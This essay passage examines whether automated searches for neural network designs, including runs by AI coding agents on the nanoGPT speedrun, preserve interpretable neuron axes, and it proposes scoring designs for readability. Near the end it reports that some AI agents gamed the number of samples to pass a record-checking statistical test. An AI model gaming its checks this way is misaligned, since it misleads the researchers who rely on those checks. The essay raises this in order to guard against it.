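People chose most of the design changes described so far, whereas an automated search generates candidate designs, trains each one briefly and keeps those with the best score. If the score counts only loss and computation, it gives no credit for a basis that people can read. This matters most in the residual stream, where preferred and arbitrary axes can give the same loss. It matters less for MLP neurons, because the elementwise functions that give them preferred axes also make the layer nonlinear. Searches have so far kept elementwise activation functions, although their scores reward the nonlinearity rather than readable neurons.

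### A score that ignores the axes

If a search ranks designs by the loss they reach after a fixed number of FLOPs, basis alignment survives only because it lowers the loss, because it comes with something else that does, or by chance.

In the residual stream, alignment seems to have almost no effect on the loss. OrthoAdam, which runs Adam along randomly rotated axes, performed almost as well as Adam. For a matrix with 4,096 outputs and a batch of one million tokens, the rotations add roughly 0.3% to the computation. Rotating the gradient and then rotating the step back takes about 8,200 multiply-adds per weight, while training on the batch takes about three million.

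Random variation between training runs can hide differences this small. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a loss of 3.28 as efficiently as possible. For its own experiments on this task, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* accepts a record only if the loss averaged over eight runs is below 3.27859. A method whose true average loss was 3.28 would pass that test by chance about once in a thousand attempts. If losses are normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between single runs. A search that compares single runs would therefore keep or discard a change with an effect smaller than that more or less at random.

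*Primer* (So et al., 2021) reports that the winning transformer design from its automated search multiplied some hidden values by −1.12, which neither helped nor hurt. A search could likewise keep a change to the axes of the residual stream that had no effect on performance.

### Why neurons are a different case

Replacing an MLP layer's elementwise function with an isotropic one would leave the layer with a single gate and probably raise a language model's loss, although nobody appears to have tested this. If the loss does rise, a search for low loss would indirectly favor keeping the neuron axes.

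A privileged basis can still be hard to interpret. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, networks reduced their loss by having rare features share neurons. A search would favour a design that encourages this sharing if the sharing lowers the loss, even if each neuron then represents several features.

The search can also change how many neurons are available to represent features. Primer's search started from a transformer with 512 channels and 2,048 neurons per layer and ended with 384 channels and 4,608 neurons. This raised the ratio from 4 neurons per channel to 12, which could let more features have their own neurons. But So and colleagues found that the wider layers helped much less in larger models, and they left this change out of the version they recommend.

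### Low precision and skipped neurons

Adding a practical goal, such as good performance at low precision, can make a search's score depend on the axes. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, an ordinary Adam model and a Muon model without outliers did equally well at 16 bits, so a search at that precision would favor neither. At 4 bits the Muon model did far better, so a search that tested candidates at that precision would select strongly against outlier channels.

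Skipping inactive neurons favours keeping a privileged basis, because it saves computation only if activity is concentrated in a few neurons. The sparse 1.5-billion-parameter model of Cetin and colleagues can skip about 66% of the multiplications in its MLP layers, but it processed text only 18.8% faster. A search scored on FLOPs would therefore favour sparse neurons much more strongly than one scored on running time.

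The two goals conflict in the MLP's hidden vector, and which one the search would satisfy would depend on the hardware and on how the score weighs memory against arithmetic.

### What earlier searches found

An automated search can find only designs in its search space, so the table lists the main searches and what each could change. None of these searches scored designs on basis alignment.

| Search | What it could change | Score | Winning component | Relation to the axes |
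|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swish, 2017 | Functions from one number to one number | Accuracy on small photographs | x times a sigmoid of x | Elementwise |
| Primer, 2021 | The program for a transformer block | Perplexity after a fixed amount of training | Squared ReLU, and filters on queries, keys and values | Elementwise, with a separate filter for each channel |
| AlphaEvolve, 2026 | Any function of a layer's activations below a FLOP limit | Error outside the training range | GELU times a wavy factor | Elementwise |
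| Coding agents, May 2026 | Optimizer, schedule and initial weights | Training steps to reach a fixed loss | A Muon variant combined with SOAP and AdamW | Mostly matrix optimizers, with some coordinate-wise steps |

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, considered only scalar functions so that the winner could replace ReLU without any other change. Every candidate was therefore elementwise. They built the candidates by combining simple operations such as squares, sines and maximums. For the largest spaces, with about 10¹² possibilities, a second network proposed functions and learned from the accuracy of small image classifiers trained with them. Simple functions beat complicated ones. The winner was

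f(x) = x · σ(βx)

where σ is the sigmoid and β is a constant or a learned parameter. It beat ReLU on all nine models in their main comparison. With β = 1 it equals SiLU, which other researchers had already proposed for reinforcement learning and which most large language models now use in their gated layers.

Primer's search, run by So and colleagues, could change much more because it assembled transformer blocks from basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. It scored each design by its perplexity after the equivalent of 24 hours of training on one of Google's TPU chips. The search tested about 25,000 designs, starting from copies of the ordinary transformer. Starting from random programs was impractical, since 78% of those of the same length could not train for more than five minutes.

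Most of the improvement came from two changes. One was squaring the output of ReLU, which keeps the neuron axes. The other was a short filter on the queries, keys and values of each attention head. Each channel gets its own three weights, which mix its value at the current token with its values at the two previous tokens:

yₜ = Axₜ + Bxₜ₋₁ + Cxₜ₋₂

Here xₜ is a head's query, key or value vector at token t, and A, B and C are diagonal matrices. A rotation R of these channels would turn A into RARᵀ, which is usually not diagonal, so the design no longer permits arbitrary rotations. The axes of the values are arbitrary in a standard transformer, so the search created preferred axes where there were none, only because the filters lowered the perplexity. Both changes made each training step slower, but training took so many fewer steps that the total computation fell. At 500 million parameters,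 Primer reached the quality of a standard T5 model with about a quarter of the computation.

A 2023 search over optimizer programs found Lion, a coordinate-wise rule that uses only signs, whereas Muon, which was designed by people, is rotation-equivariant. Primer's search could not have found either one because its search space did not include the optimizer.

The main track of the nanoGPT speedrun is broader, since contestants may change the architecture, optimizer and low-level code to shorten the training time. METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut training from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Early records introduced squared ReLU, and the third introduced Muon. Squared ReLU is an elementwise activation function and Muon is an equivariant optimizer, so together they should weaken outlier channels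 but keep the neuron axes privileged. The list of records includes only ideas that worked, so we can't tell from it whether anyone tried an isotropic activation function.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. The agents improved distributed training, the gating of skip connections, and memory access, wrote a faster routine for the loss function, and adjusted the learning rate and the length of training sequences. None of these changes replaced the activation function or the optimizer.

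### Searches that language models run

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, applied it to activation functions. The search started from ReLU and could propose any Python function that returned an array of the same shape as its input and stayed within a FLOP limit. They trained small networks with each proposed function on artificial formulas and measured the error on inputs outside the training range.

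The search first rediscovered known functions, including SiLU, then combined them with waves, and later began to use averages over a batch of inputs. The table compares four of the functions. Its last two columns come from new networks trained on ImageNet photographs and on CLRS, a set of tasks that imitate classical algorithms.

| Function | Elementwise | Error in the search | ImageNet accuracy | CLRS score |
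|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Yes | 0.093 | 73.5% | 0.862 |
| GELU | Yes | 0.079 | 74.5% | 0.874 |
| GELU-Sinc | Yes | 0.069 | 73.9% | 0.887 |
| Turbulent | No | 0.030 | 61.0% | 0.833 |

Of these four, Turbulent had the lowest error in the search but did worst on both larger tasks. It adds ripples whose size depends on the mean and spread of all the activations in the batch, so one neuron's output depends on the others. It is not rotation-equivariant either, because it still applies a curved function to each coordinate. GELU-Sinc, which multiplies GELU by a factor that oscillates near zero, transferred better. In this search, the elementwise functions did well because they generalized, which the search's score did not capture.

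An isotropic function would also have fitted the search space, since it needs only the vector's length and one rescaling. None of the four new functions that Vitvitskyi and colleagues study most closely is isotropic. This is only weak evidence against isotropic functions, because the search started from ReLU and took its proposals from language models trained on the published literature, where most activation functions are elementwise.

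Coding agents have also searched for optimizers. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the agents Codex and Claude Code made about 10,000 runs in two weeks on the speedrun's optimizer track, which fixes the architecture and data and counts only training steps. Claude Code reached the target loss in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the human record.

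The winning recipes from Codex and Claude Code treat the neuron axes differently. Both use Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon, and SOAP for the MLP and value matrices. Codex's recipe kept a light version of NorMuon, which rescales each neuron's update separately, while Claude Code's had it switched off. Their results differ by 20 steps, which gives little reason to think either choice scores much better, though the agents had seen each other's earlier work and the recipes also differ in other ways. In the same contest, Dewulf and colleagues set a record by combining Aurora with existing methods, so equalizing the neurons' updates can help.

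A step count also leaves out the resources each step uses. SOAP needs far more memory than Muon, which doesn't matter on this track but would in a search scored on hardware cost. Both recipes also include AdamW settings, presumably for the embeddings, so they retain a possible source of outlier channels.

The agents mostly recombined other people's ideas. When Prime Intellect required them to propose something new, neither improved on the baseline. They also kept adding components and rarely tested whether older ones still helped. A separate round of deletions, along with some retuning, improved Claude Code's record by about 20 steps. A component that affects the axes could similarly stay in a recipe after it stopped lowering the loss, because no agent had tested removing it.

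In August 2026, Prime Intellect repeated the experiment with 18 models, 153 runs and no internet access. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, took 2,726 steps, compared with 3,290 for the starting recipe and 2,600 for the best result claimed by a human. The company found no fundamentally new method in any run. The models mostly discovered the same improvements, such as better use of gradient statistics, limits on the size of weights and updates, and averaging weights near the end of training. The better models differed from the others mainly in testing ideas more carefully.

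In one experiment from these runs, Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, searched for coefficients that would make Muon's Newton-Schulz iteration more exact. In a simulation, the new coefficients brought all singular values to between 0.9991 and 1.0009, compared with 0.68 to 1.13 for the existing ones. But the trained model's loss was 0.002 higher with the new coefficients, so Kimi K3 rejected them. Both sets give an equivariant step, so choosing between them could not have given the residual stream preferred axes.

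The program used to run a model seems to matter less than the model. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared different programs for running the same models on the speedrun and found that the choice of program had little effect on the final records compared with the noise.

People still do much of this searching, and they may be cheaper than agents for larger budgets. METR (2026) later estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. In its preliminary agent runs, the budget above which people became more cost-effective than agents was somewhere between $0 and $3,000. People and agents work towards the same score, so replacing people with agents would not by itself change what the contest selects.

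Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Fortune (2026) reported that an agent set up by Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. METR cautions that training a model with 124 million parameters probably differs a lot from training one with more than 100 billion. Muon did carry over, and several developers of large models now use it.

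### Whether interpretability tools would keep up

Bird warns that isotropic functions would make many current tools less effective, and this would be equally true if an automated search chose such a function. The concern is serious for sparse autoencoders, which need recurring directions. However, none of the winning components in these searches is isotropic.

The case for adaptation rests on tools that don't use the axes, such as probes and autoencoders, because researchers can refit them on a new design. Researchers can also use automated search to improve these tools. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to generate and evaluate about 2,500 probe designs. The search greatly improved the starting designs, but the researchers spent considerable effort setting it up and had to investigate why results on held-out data lagged behind the scores that the search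 was optimizing.

Probes are easy to score because they can be tested on labelled examples. Tools for discovering unknown features have no such labels. An autoencoder can produce plausible descriptions even for a network with random weights, so a search that optimized those descriptions might make them more plausible without improving the tool.

Vitvitskyi and colleagues suggest another way to keep automatically found designs understandable. Language models write comments explaining why each proposed function should work, and researchers can test those explanations. But the explanations can be wrong. A language model commented that one function, FISG, detects unusual inputs by analysing the frequencies in a layer's list of activations, but those frequencies depend on the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary in an ordinary network. FISG was also among the functions that did much worse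 than ReLU on images.

How often designs change may matter as much as whether the changes remove privileged bases. The speedrun's 77 records came about nine days apart on average. If large models changed at a similar pace, researchers would have to refit autoencoders and check their features repeatedly, even if most changes did not affect the axes.

### Readability as a second objective

A search could include readability directly by minimizing

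J = L − λA

where L is the loss, A is a readability score between 0 and 1, and λ determines how much loss the search will accept for more readability. For example, A might be the share of neurons that a person or a language model can describe with one rule. With λ = 0.01, raising that share from 35% to 60%, as SoLU did in most of the models tested, would justify an increase in loss of up to 0.0025. That is about twice the standard deviation between single speedrun runs.

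A more cautious rule would use readability only to break ties. The search would choose the most readable design among those whose loss is within the noise of the best one. This would sacrifice almost no performance, but it helps only if some efficient designs are more readable than others. The sparse activations of Cetin and colleagues suggest that useful trade-offs exist with little loss of efficiency, while weight-sparse transformers suggest that a large λ could reduce efficiency drastically.

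A could be defined as how much more readable the neurons are than randomly rotated mixtures of them, so that it measures alignment with the axes specifically. Testing thousands of designs this way would take a lot of compute, so a search could screen candidates with a faster measure, such as kurtosis, and run the full test only on designs that are about to set a record.

A design could easily raise its kurtosis without making any neuron clearer. For example, it could fix one neuron at a large constant value and move the feature that neuron represented to a neighbouring layer. Subtracting each neuron's average over many inputs would prevent this, but a neuron that reached an activation of 20 on arbitrary rare tokens would still raise the kurtosis.

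Scores based on descriptions have their own weaknesses. If researchers judge neurons by their strongest activations, the search may choose an activation function that sharpens those and leaves features mixed together in the weaker ones, as SoLU may have done. The search could also raise the score by adding neurons that are easy to describe. Suppose 35% of a layer's 4,000 neurons are readable. Adding 1,000 neurons that each respond to one common word would raise the share to 48% without making any of the original neurons easier to understand. Weighting each neuron by how much ablating it raises the loss would reduce this effect.

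Such gaming is a realistic risk. The AlphaEvolve search produced elaborate functions that scored very well by exploiting statistics of the artificial data, and in earlier runs of Prime Intellect's experiments, some agents gamed the number of samples to pass the statistical test. The company then fixed the random seeds and froze the program that checks records, so that agents could not change either. To protect a readability test in a similar way, researchers could draw the random rotation and the test text only after the search submits a design, and check the descriptions with a different language model from the one that guided the search.

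Researchers could begin without a new search, because Prime Intellect has published the traces and recipes from its August runs. They could train models with the starting recipe and the 2,726-step recipe to the same loss, then compare the kurtosis of the residual streams and the readability of the neurons before and after a random rotation. Both recipes use the same architecture, so any consistent difference would come from the agents' changes to the optimizer, schedule and initial weights.
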